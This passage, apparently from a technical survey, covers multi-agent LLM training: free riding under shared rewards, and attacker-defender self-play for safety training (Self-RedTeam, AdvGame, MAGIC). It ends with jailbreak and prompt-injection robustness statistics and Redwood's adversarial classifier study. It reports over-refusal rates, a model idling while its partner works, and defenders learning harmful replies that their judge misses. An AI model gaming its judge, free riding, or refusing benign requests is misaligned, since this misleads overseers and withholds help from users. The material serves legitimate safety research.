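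The main tests used GSM8K and ANLI, a set of questions about whether one statement follows from another, written to fool language models. Park and colleagues trained copies of a model on ANLI and had three of them discuss GSM8K problems. Their accuracy rose from 67.7% on the first turn to 72.0% on the third, while that of untrained copies fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. When copies were trained on GSM8K and tested on ANLI, they scored 50.7% on the third turn, compared with 46.8% for untrained copies. Without discussion, copies trained and tested on GSM8K scored 60.4% and 61.1%, compared with 60.9% for the original model. The training had improved the copies' use of each other's answers but barely changed their knowledge of the task.

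Joint training can therefore raise expected accuracy over a discussion, at least in small models. The martingale theorem still holds, but it applies to copies that give every answer equal weight, and the trained copies no longer do. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if training makes each model's private critique favour the truth. The proof assumes training has this effect, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that it can. When they instead fine-tuned the model to imitate the best tenth of 12,800 recorded discussions, its accuracy on both later turns fell about 11 points below the untrained model's.

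### Who earned the reward?

A shared reward can also teach a model to do nothing useful. Suppose model A answers first and is right on 80% of problems. Model B reads A's answer and gives the team's final answer, and both receive 1 point if it is right. B can copy A, which earns 0.80 on average, or rework the problem and choose between the two results. Reworking earns only 0.78 at first, though with practice it would earn 0.90. Because copying initially earns more, each update makes it more likely, and B stops reworking before it has had enough practice to improve. The team ends up at 80%, which A could have scored alone, and B receives the same reward as A while free riding on its answers.

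Credit assignment means working out how much of a joint reward each model should receive. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free riding among five recurring failures of such training. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports it in ReMA, a method that trains one model to plan and another to carry out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning model often produced blank output while the planner did the work instead, and wrong answers followed.

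One remedy is to credit each model with the team's score minus what the team would have scored without it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the joint reward minus the reward when the Solver works alone, so the Thinker gets no credit for a correct answer the Solver would have reached alone.

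This helps less with free riding than it seems to. In the example above, the team scores 0.80 without B, so B's credit is 0 for copying and −0.02 for reworking, and copying still earns 0.02 more. Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged, provided the subtracted score doesn't depend on what the model did. The subtraction can make training less noisy, because a model no longer gets credit for a pointless step on a problem the team would have solved anyway. But it doesn't make training reinforce a clumsy first attempt at checking.

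On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, counterfactual credit scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than a shared reward with four small models. On AMC23, a smaller set, it scored 15 points higher with one model and 12.5 points lower with another. These were single runs, and counterfactual credit used extra computation.

Park and colleagues instead changed the incentive, adding bonuses for correcting a mistake and penalties for abandoning a right answer. When they strengthened these incentives for cases where the majority was right, copies of the model dropped a right answer that the majority shared in 2.7% of cases, down from 5.3%. The change didn't make copies with wrong answers any more likely to switch to the right one, and the overall gain was modest.

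More recent methods assign credit to individual models in other ways during training. *Compositional RL* (2026) trains one model while keeping its partners fixed, and compares outcomes within a group of attempts to find that model's contribution. *Collaborative Learning and Reasoning over Model Slices* (2026) scores each step as well as the final result, and updates each model only on the steps it took.

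Free riding is harder to avoid when helping means giving something up. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this problem as moral hazard in teams, and Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned it into a text game. An agent can do a small job for itself, worth 0.35 points, or skip the job and spend a fee to learn which of a colleague's options is unsafe. Warning the colleague makes the team succeed, which is worth 1 point, and the agent gets a share of that. With a fee of 0.10 and a share of 40%, an agent that helps gives up 0.45 points and gets 0.40, so it does better by not helping, even though the team would gain far more than the agent gives up.

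Malenfant told current models the payoffs and varied the fee and the share. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the break-even point and always helped when it was just above. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping left it worse off, although it had ranked the payoffs correctly. So we can't predict what a model will do from the payoffs alone.

A high team score doesn't prove that agents are cooperating. When an automatic optimiser changed the prompts for Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of agents paying for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The optimised prompts relied on the unsafe option in the game always looking the most valuable. When Malenfant reversed this pattern, success fell to zero.

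### Copies that swap roles, and copies that specialise

In *Coevolving with the Other You*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024) train two copies of a model, a pioneer and an observer. The pioneer answers alone, the observer answers after reading the pioneer's reply, and each receives the sum of both rewards. The copies swap roles periodically, so an observer that has learned only to repeat the pioneer's reply must soon answer by itself. After training, either copy can work alone with no extra compute.

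This work mainly measured stability during optimisation. GPT-2 Large was trained to complete film reviews so that a sentiment model would rate them as positive. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a single copy reached a similar reward, but after 100 updates its KL divergence from the original model was more than twice as large. A model with twice as many parameters also kept drifting, so the second copy's extra parameters don't explain the difference. When the observer no longer received the pioneer's reply, the partner's reward acted like noise and training became less steady. Less drift limits the opportunity for reward hacking, but it doesn't show that the reviews were better. On GSM8K, the trained Llama-2-7B solved only 18% of test problems at the first attempt.

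*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole group of models after training. Three generators give first answers and three critics revise them. Each generator then trains on its own first answers that match the group's final majority answer, and each critic trains on discussions in which its final answer matched the majority. Because this supervised imitation uses no answer key, a mistake that most of the group shares becomes training data, just as models rewarded for agreement could settle on a shared wrong answer.

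On competition maths, a group of Phi-3 models scored 53.4% when they held discussions without fine-tuning, 56.8% when one model was fine-tuned and its copies held the discussion, and 58.8% when each member was fine-tuned separately. The 2-point gain from separate training is within the margin of error, but the gain with LLaMA-3 was 5 points. When training was repeated, a single model stopped improving after one round and then got worse, while the separately trained group reached 66.0% after five rounds. Training each member on its own answers kept their approaches different.

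### Comparing with a vote at equal cost

The table compares voting with discussion in experiments by Du, Choi, Park and Subramaniam and their colleagues, in that order. The last column gives the number of answers each method generates per question.

| Models and test | Vote (%) | Discussion (%) | Answers (vote / discussion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, grade-school maths, untrained | 81.0 | 85.0 | 3 / 6 or more |
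| Qwen2.5-7B, seven tests, untrained | 76.9 | 73.8 | 5 / 15 |
| Phi-3, GSM8K, untrained | 67.7 | 64.0 | 3 / 9 |
| Phi-3, GSM8K, trained together on ANLI | 67.7 | 72.0 | 3 / 9 |
| Phi-3, competition maths, untrained | 47.2 | 53.4 | 3 / 6 or more |
| Phi-3, competition maths, fine-tuned | 48.6 | 58.8 | 3 / 6 or more |

The two methods used different numbers of answers in all of these comparisons. In the Qwen experiment, voting won with a third as many answers, which strengthens the case for it. The difference weakens the case for joint training, because extra answers alone can improve accuracy. On GSM8K, going from a single Phi-3 answer to a vote of three raised accuracy from 60.9% to 67.7%. Trained discussion scored 4.3 points higher than the vote of three, but a vote of nine might well match that.

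The studies also report different gains from voting. On grade-school maths, Choi and colleagues found that a vote of five raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 73.9% to 87.3%. Subramaniam and colleagues found that a vote of three raised LLaMA-3 8B's from 75.0% to 76.4%, which makes discussion look much better. The number of voters may explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it. A fair test of joint training would compare discussion with a vote over the same number of answers, drawn from a model that had received the same amount of training on its own.

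## Training an attacker and a defender together

The methods in the previous section reward models for helping one another. To make a model safe under hostile input, researchers instead pit an attacker, which tries to draw out bad replies, against a defender, which learns not to give them.

### Why fixed safety data leaves gaps

Developers usually teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests by training it on a fixed collection of them. The model learns to refuse those requests and similar ones, but an attacker can look for wordings the collection lacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The model gave harmful answers to 2.7% of the plainly worded harmful requests in WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark, to 30.3% of those whose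 wording disguised their purpose, and to 86.4% of the disguised requests in another collection, WildJailbreak.

A developer can train a second model to find such wordings automatically. But if the defender stays fixed, the attacker tends to repeat whatever works. In one such run by Liu and colleagues, 86.3% of the attacks used a single tactic. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attacker for which 78% of the output was about stealing or killing.

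Their remedy was an early game in which both sides learn over conversations of several turns. It uses a population of attackers to represent human testers with different backgrounds, and adds a bonus for variety. The procedure searches for a mixture of attackers and a mixture of defenders that together approximate a Nash equilibrium. It measures progress by exploitability, the amount a player could still gain by switching to its best response. Keeping a population of language models takes a lot of computation, and the three systems compared here each use only one attacker.

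### One round, three sets of rules

The three systems share the same loop:

1. The program draws a seed, a plainly worded request already labelled harmful or benign.
2. The attacker rewrites the seed, and is supposed to keep its purpose.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies.
4. A judge, which is another language model, assesses the reply.
5. Reinforcement learning or preference training updates the attacker and the defender.

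They differ in whether the two players share weights, in how the attacker earns its reward, and in when each player learns.

| System | Weights | Attacker's main reward | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (June 2025) | Shared | The defender's, with the sign reversed | Both together |
| AdvGame (December 2025) | Separate | The defender's, with harmful and benign swapped | Both together |
| MAGIC (February 2026) | Separate | The defender's, with the sign reversed | In turn |

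In Self-RedTeam, a system by Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. It follows different instructions in each role, and neither role sees the other's reasoning. Half the seed prompts go to the attacker for rewriting, and the other half go straight to the defender so that it also practises on requests the attacker hasn't rewritten.

### A safety theorem in two lines

Liu and colleagues first analyse a simplified game. The judge scores an unsafe reply −1 and a safe reply between 0 and 1. A bare refusal is unhelpful but still scores at least 0 because it is safe. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

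1. An attacker could always send one chosen prompt. Since no such switch helps it, the defender's score on every prompt is at least V.
2. The defender could refuse everything and score at least 0. Since this switch doesn't help it either, V is at least 0.

Every prompt therefore scores at least 0, and an unsafe reply would score −1.

The theorem is about the judge's score, so a harmful reply that the judge passes counts as safe. It also doesn't establish that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests, the trained 7B model still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, whereas the figure would be zero at the theorem's equilibrium. The answers were judged by WildGuard, which had also supplied the training rewards.

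A model that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem and can be the defender in an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which refusal is the best reply. The defender then can't do better than refuse, and the attacker can't do better by changing its prompts, because every prompt gets a refusal and scores the same.

### What benign requests change

To prevent this, all three systems mix benign requests into training and let the attacker make them look suspicious. In Self-RedTeam, the defender gains or loses points for harmfulness and for refusal separately. If each is worth one point, the totals are:

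| Request and reply | Harmfulness | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful request, answered harmlessly | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful request, answered harmfully | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign request, answered | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Benign request, refused | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything averages 1 point on an even mix of harmful and benign requests, while one that tells them apart averages 2. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, so it gains from needless refusals as well as harmful answers. It also gets a reward for preserving the seed's purpose, because otherwise it could turn every benign request into a harmful one and the defender would be right to refuse them all.

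These additions complicate the theorem. Liu and colleagues treat the ban on refusing benign requests as a limit on the defender's strategies, and state that the theorem then applies "verbatim". But the second line of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the ban excludes. The proof instead needs a defender that is always safe and never refuses a benign request. The training is meant to produce such a defender, so its existence is a substantive assumption.

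### AdvGame: swapping the categories

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to giving the attacker the opposite of the defender's reward. Such an attacker could win by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is a poor answer to any request but doesn't expose a safety problem. Their method, AdvGame, developed largely at Meta, instead rewards the attacker when the defender mistakes a harmful request for a benign one, or the reverse. The attacker does well if the defender gives a helpful reply when the seed is harmful or avoids the request when the seed is benign. Gibberish does neither, so the attacker gets no reward for it.

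Let c be the seed's category (harmful or benign), s the seed, x the attacker's rewritten request and y the defender's reply. The attacker ρ and the defender π are separate models with separate objectives:

attacker: maximise the average of R_att(c, s, x, y) − β log[ρ(x|c, s)/ρ_ref(x|c, s)]

defender: maximise the average of R_def(c, s, x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The last term in each line is a KL penalty (β = 0.1) that keeps both models' output close to ordinary, readable text. The defender's formula conditions only on x because the defender must infer whether a request is harmful.

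The main version of AdvGame trains both models on comparisons instead of numerical rewards. A judge compares two outputs and picks the better one, since language models choose between two replies more reliably than they score one. For a benign seed, the defender's better reply is the more helpful one. For a harmful seed, it is the better deflection, meaning a reply that offers safe information on a related subject. One training step goes as follows:

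1. The attacker writes two versions of the seed.
2. The defender writes two replies to each version.
3. The judge picks the better reply in each pair, by the defender's criterion.
4. The judge compares the two versions by the attacker's criterion, using the winning reply to each. A version that has lost the seed's purpose loses to one that has kept it.
5. The program updates the attacker on the pair of versions and the defender on the pairs of replies, using the DPO loss.
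6. It updates a running average of each model's past weights. These averaged models write the texts in steps 1 and 2 of the next round.

With averaging, each player trains against a smoothed version of the other instead of its latest version. Paulus and colleagues give the average a decay rate of 0.95. This usually means that each update keeps 95% of the old average, which gives it a memory of roughly 20 updates, but their printed formula puts the 95% on the current weights. DPO suits this arrangement well because it can learn from texts that a slightly different model wrote.

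They also prove that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium, but the proof treats each prompt as a separate problem and gives the ideal defender the seed and its category, which a real defender doesn't have. If the attacker could make a harmful request and a benign one read identically, the best reply would depend on how often each occurs, so a prompt could no longer be analyzed separately from the attacker's strategy.

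### MAGIC: a good reply to every prompt

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that even at a Nash equilibrium, the defender can be unsafe on some prompts. Suppose there are two prompts, and the attacker always sends the first, which the defender refuses for a score of 0. On the second, the defender would give a safe and useful reply (score 1) 60% of the time and an unsafe one (score −1) 40% of the time, for an average of 0.2. The attacker has no reason to switch to a prompt that gives the defender a higher score, so the defender never receives the second prompt and has no reason to improve its reply. This is a Nash equilibrium in which every prompt has an average score of at least 0, yet the defender would still reply unsafely to the second prompt 40% of the time.

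Because the attacker moves first and the defender sees the move, MAGIC uses a stricter condition, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires each player's strategy to be the best after every possible move, including moves the other player never makes, so the defender must give a highest-scoring reply to every prompt. Refusing always scores at least 0, so the highest-scoring reply does too, and the defender never gives an unsafe reply.

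That proof does not depend on the attacker. A defender that gives the best reply to every prompt is safe whoever sends the prompts, and the proof holds whether or not the game is zero-sum. Training an attacker can still help in practice, because a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts and trains on only a tiny sample of them. An attacker that learns can keep shifting that sample towards prompts the defender still handles badly.

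MAGIC approximates this equilibrium by alternating between training the defender with the attacker frozen and training the attacker with the defender frozen. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for one input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Safety-trained models often refuse to play the attacker, so Wen and colleagues first train their attacker on worked examples. Paulus and colleagues had the same problem with Llama 3.1, so they started from a version with its safety training removed.

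### Results before and after training

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of Llama without its safety training. Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Wen and colleagues trained those two and Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. The first four rows show attack success rates on disguised requests or jailbreaks, so lower is better. HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests, and DAN is a collection of jailbreaks. The next two rows show the share of benign requests the model answered in WildJailbreak's disguised benign set and in XSTest, whose requests sound dangerous but are harmless. AlpacaEval 2 measures general helpfulness as the share of comparisons won against a reference model.

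| Test | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 86.4 → 48.9 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 38.6 → 1.2 | 36.5 → 2.3 |
| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 31.6 → 4.7 | 36.3 → 5.5 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 32.7 → 4.3 |
| WildJailbreak, benign | 99.2 → 97.9 | 100.0 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 96.8 |
| XSTest, benign | 94.8 → 96.0 | 82.4 → 81.2 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
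| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.4 → 34.9 | 29.9 → 27.6 | 33.7 → 33.2 |

All three systems made the model much safer with only slightly more over-refusal, but the drawbacks were larger with other base models. AdvGame cut Llama's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of disguised benign requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. Self-RedTeam cut Llama's attack success rate from 67.5% to 21.4%, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. MAGIC lowered Llama's scores only a little, but Qwen2.5-14B fell from 38.1% to 31.0% on AlpacaEval and from 93.6% to 88.8% on XSTest.

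Self-RedTeam lowered the WildJailbreak rate of the Llama copy without safety training from 99.1% to 24.0%. The model also answered fewer of the disguised benign requests, down from nearly all of them to 80.6%.

The columns of the table aren't directly comparable, because each team used a different judge. The untrained model's rate on WildJailbreak alone varies from 69.6% to 86.4%. The other two teams also tested the Self-RedTeam model that Liu and colleagues released, which allows a fairer comparison. On WildJailbreak, Paulus and colleagues measured a rate of 41.1%, and Wen and colleagues measured 44.2%. Both teams confirm a large improvement, and both found their own systems safer than Self-RedTeam. On DAN, however, neither found any real improvement from Self-RedTeam. The rate stayed at 36.3% in one test and went from 32.7% to 32.3% in the other, whereas Liu and colleagues report a fall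 from 39.0% to 22.2%. The released model may differ from the one in Liu and colleagues' final paper, but the DAN result still needs checking.

The choice of judge matters for MAGIC too. Qwen3Guard supplied the rewards for training and also scored most of the tests. On plain HarmBench requests, the rate fell from 25.0% before training to 1.9% after, as judged by Qwen3Guard. When Wen and colleagues ran the plain requests through different software with GPT-4o as the judge, the rate fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. Differences in set-up may explain part of this gap, but a model trained on one judge's verdicts can also learn to give harmful responses that the judge misses.

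Liu and colleagues tried to rule this out for Self-RedTeam by training with Qwen3Guard and testing with WildGuard. The rate on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, lower than the 48.9% when they used WildGuard for both. So the improvement doesn't depend on exploiting WildGuard's particular errors, though it could still depend on errors the two judges share.

### Does the attacker need to learn?

Joint training is worthwhile only if a defender does better after training against an attacker that learns than after training on fixed attacks. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-14B. The model gave harmful answers to 50.5% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak after training on fixed attacks, and to 37.2% after self-play, in which the attacker also learned. Both runs included training to imitate the original model's replies to harmless requests, which protected helpfulness. Self-play without imitation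 lowered the rate of harmful answers further, to 27.2%, but cut the AlpacaEval score from 36.9% to 21.0%. With imitation, the AlpacaEval score was 38.1%.

In AdvGame, keeping the attacker fixed raised the attack success rate from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. Two parts of the design that have less to do with the game mattered more. The WildJailbreak rate was 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing pairs, and 49.5% when the current models wrote the training texts instead of averaged versions of those models. Most of AdvGame's advantage therefore seems to come from better feedback and steadier training, and less from the attacker's learning.

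The ablations of MAGIC, which also use Qwen2.5-7B, show a different pattern. In "No game", the defender trains only on plain harmful requests. In "Untrained start", the attacker starts without training on the worked examples.

| Version | WildJailbreak, harmful | WildJailbreak, benign | XSTest, benign | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No game | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
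| Untrained start | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| Full system | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The full system gives harmful answers more often than the other three, but it answers far more disguised benign requests than the version without a game and is more helpful than the other two. Wen and colleagues describe this as a better balance, which is true on XSTest and AlpacaEval. The evidence is weaker on WildJailbreak alone. There, the average of the share of harmful requests handled safely and the share of benign requests answered is 88.5% for the full system and 89.5% with a fixed attacker. On that test, the learning attacker seems to have made the defender more willing to answer both kinds of request, but no better at telling them apart.

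The teams also disagree about whether the defender should reason before replying. With Self-RedTeam, removing the private reasoning cut the share of disguised benign requests that Llama answered from 93.6% to 52.8%. With MAGIC, adding reasoning to the defender cut Qwen's XSTest score from 94.5% to 70.0%. The base models and training methods differ, so neither result settles the question.

### Should the two players share weights?

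Using one model for both roles saves memory. Liu and colleagues report that self-play needed no extra memory and took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, roughly in line with the additional training examples. However, each update to the shared model has to serve two opposed objectives. The researchers found it critical to normalise each role's rewards separately, so the program compares attacks only with other attacks and replies only with other replies.

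*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that GRPO's learning signal is exactly zero when a program scores the same output in both roles of a symmetric zero-sum game and normalises the scores together, because every gain in one role cancels a loss in the other. The proof doesn't cover systems that normalise each role's scores separately, so it supports Self-RedTeam's use of separate normalisation but isn't evidence against sharing weights in general.

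Wen and colleagues argue that the opposed objectives still pull the shared weights in conflicting directions. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) found that applying both updates to the same weights reduces the squared size of the combined update by 0.9%. The conflict was systematic, but it seems too small to explain the large differences between the systems. The proposed compromise is for the two roles to share a base model but have separate adapters, which are small sets of additional weights.

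Paulus and colleagues object to sharing one model between the two roles for a different reason. They consider a defender unsafe if it can write attacks when prompted, because a user could prompt it too. This is a reasonable worry about releasing a shared model. Lower attack success rates don't resolve it, because a model can refuse harmful requests and still help someone write attacks on other models. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) favors sharing, and presents the tension between attacking and defending as what makes one model good at both.

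None of these teams describes an ablation that changes only the weight sharing. The closest comparison is a version of AdvGame that uses numerical scores and GRPO, which Paulus and colleagues describe as Self-RedTeam with separate weights and a non-zero-sum reward. Its attack success rates were 14.9% on HarmBench (compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam), 31.7% on DAN (compared with 36.3%) and 22.3% on WildJailbreak (compared with 41.1%). The two changes together made a large difference on WildJailbreak and a small one on the other tests, but the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible.

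### Should the reward be zero-sum?

Paulus and colleagues' objection about gibberish applies to only part of Self-RedTeam's reward. Assume that each reward component is worth one point and that the judge labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. A defender that answers a harmful request with gibberish then scores 0 instead of the 2 it would get for refusing, so the attacker gains. Gibberish in reply to a benign request counts as an answer and scores the full 2, so the attacker gains nothing. The attacker does best when the defender gives a harmful answer, which scores the defender −2. The attacker therefore has some incentive to elicit gibberish, but a stronger one to find real failures.

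*Be Your Own Red Teamer* argues that a zero-sum reward stabilises self-play by preventing solutions in which both players' scores rise together. If the attacker could earn points for requests that also raise the defender's score, the two might learn to cooperate in ways that expose no failures. AdvGame's swapped reward makes this less likely than most non-zero-sum rewards would, because a reply can't both help with a request and avoid it.

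MAGIC combines a zero-sum safety reward with separate weights for the attacker and defender, so whether the reward should be zero-sum and whether the two should share weights are separate questions. It also did well on safety, so a large improvement doesn't require replacing the zero-sum reward. In practice none of these games is exactly zero-sum, because attackers are also rewarded for things like following the required format.

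### Attackers that repeat themselves, defenders that forget

Later systems have kept the attacker and defender as separate models and tried to make the contest between them more varied. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *CHASE* (2026) both update the two models in turn with GRPO. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable in AdvGame, but Bullwinkel and colleagues got it to work by normalising each part of the reward separately and training the attacker alone first, so that the defender didn't dominate from the start. Their defender reached competitive safety and stayed useful, but the attacks became less varied as training went on, and two recent remedies didn't help.

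A narrow attacker can make training look more successful than it is. Wen and colleagues paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training and found that the contest gradually stabilised, which they interpret as approaching an equilibrium. It could also stabilise because the attacker has stopped finding new strategies. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by MAGIC's first author, describes the outcome of standard joint training as a "shallow equilibrium" that makes the remaining safety gap look smaller than it is. The attacker settles on a few successful strategies, and the defender, now trained only against those, loses its resistance to earlier ones.

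DACE addresses both problems. It sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of risk and 10 styles, and pays the attacker a bonus for using neglected cells of the grid. An attack in the emptiest cell earns the full bonus, however long training has been running. (The attacker declares its own cell, so it could learn to mislabel its attacks. Yu and colleagues check for this afterwards.)

For the defender, DACE stores successful attacks and replays them. Each stored attack has a count s of successes and a count f of failures, and its estimated chance of working is

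(1 + s)/(2 + s + f)

At the start of each round, the program shrinks both counts by 10%, because old results are less informative once the defender has changed. A new attack starts with one success. If the defender refuses it in the next round, the estimate is 1.9/3.9, or 49%, and the attack stays in the store. If the defender refuses it again in the round after that, the estimate falls to 38%, below the 45% threshold, and the program discards the attack. This keeps a single lucky refusal from removing a dangerous attack from training. The program also chooses attacks for replay partly at random, in a way that gives uncertain ones a chance to be tried again.

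Yu and colleagues report more varied attacks and better resistance to attacks from outside the training set than with earlier joint training. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI sought variety in a different way, by scaling up the attacker's training and the range of situations it trains in, and used the resulting model to harden GPT-5.6.

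## Does the robustness hold against new attacks, and who uses it?

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC made models safer on fixed collections of hostile prompts, but a real attacker can write a new prompt and keep changing it until it works. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads while doing a job, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. Developers who train their products against automated attackers now worry about these injections as much as about jailbreaks.

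### Known attacks, unfamiliar attackers and adaptive ones

The simplest test is to run a model on a fixed set of known attacks. It is easy to repeat, but the developer may have trained on similar prompts, and the way researchers collect the attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose they try 1,000 prompts on an old model and keep the 100 that work. If 100 of the original 1,000 also work on a new model, but independently of which ones worked on the old model, only about 10 of the kept prompts will work on the new one, and it will look ten times safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a set of this kind, which attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that the earlier models' low scores on it are therefore expected.

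A harder test uses attackers that played no part in training. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set came from such an attacker, which helps to show whether Astra learned to resist attacks or only to recognise the patterns of the attackers it trained against. But those prompts don't adapt to Astra's responses.

An adaptive attacker studies the defended model's replies and revises its attack, and in the most demanding tests it also knows how the defence works. In another of OpenAI's tests, attackers not used in training probe the model over several turns. They get n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too, but a pass only means that these attackers failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence robust, and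 that researchers can at most try hard to break it and fail.

### One attempt in a hundred

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model resists 99% of attacks (p = 1%), an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 300 times has a 95% chance.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is usually not true of real attempts. Suppose a model does ten kinds of task, and an attack works 10% of the time on one of them and never on the other nine. A single attempt on a randomly chosen task succeeds 1% of the time, so the formula predicts a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But if all 100 attempts are on the same randomly chosen task, the chance is only about 10%, because the attacker almost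 certainly succeeds on the weak task and never succeeds on the others. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, succeeds more often than the formula predicts.

Measurements on Anthropic's Claude Opus models show how far off the formula can be. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Opus 4.6 row is for a model operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, and the other rows are from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. All figures are percentages.

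| Model and attempts | One attempt | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7 | 38.2 | 33.6 |
| Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7 | 99.2 | 63 |
| Opus 4.6, 200 attempts | 17.8 | over 99.9 | 78.6 |
| Opus 4.8, 15 attempts | 0.5 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Opus 5, 15 attempts | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, and greatly overestimates it for long runs, as we would expect if some targets are much harder to attack than others. It is still a better guide to the risk than the single-attempt rate. The risk also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment.

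An agent that never fails in testing may still fail in use. Opus 5's browser agent resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, an agent with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still get through all 129 without a failure about one time in twenty.

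### The injury classifier of 2022

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to train away such rare failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a harmless task as a stand-in for a dangerous one. One model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured, and each injury it let through counted as a catastrophe.

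After training the classifier on ordinary fan fiction, the team attacked it in three rounds and trained a new version on all the data after each:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier passed as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the versions that still got through, for another 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words affecting the classifier's score and suggested replacements. This gave 4,904 more.

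The final classifier took about twice as long to beat as the original. Contractors needed 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The failures also seemed milder. In samples of ten, the worst passage the original classifier missed implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst the final one missed implied only that a character's father was dead. One researcher rated the passages without knowing which classifier had missed each one.

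On ordinary stories, the miss rate did not improve. The original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages, and the later ones missed 2 or 3. With so few failures to start from, the test could hardly have shown an improvement. The rate was low largely because the system blocked any continuation to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. This strict threshold also blocked a quarter of the harmless continuations, though raters found the stories about as good as before. If a miss could cause a real catastrophe, the rate of about 800 in a million would still be too high.

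Redwood's team later decided that its first public account had been too positive. A team member had needed only about 40 minutes to write a flagrantly violent passage that the final classifier failed to flag. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks. It thought it should have retrained the classifier far more often, so that contractors would have had to abandon tricks that no longer worked. Later self-play systems retrain the defender after every batch of attacks.

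### Twelve published defences

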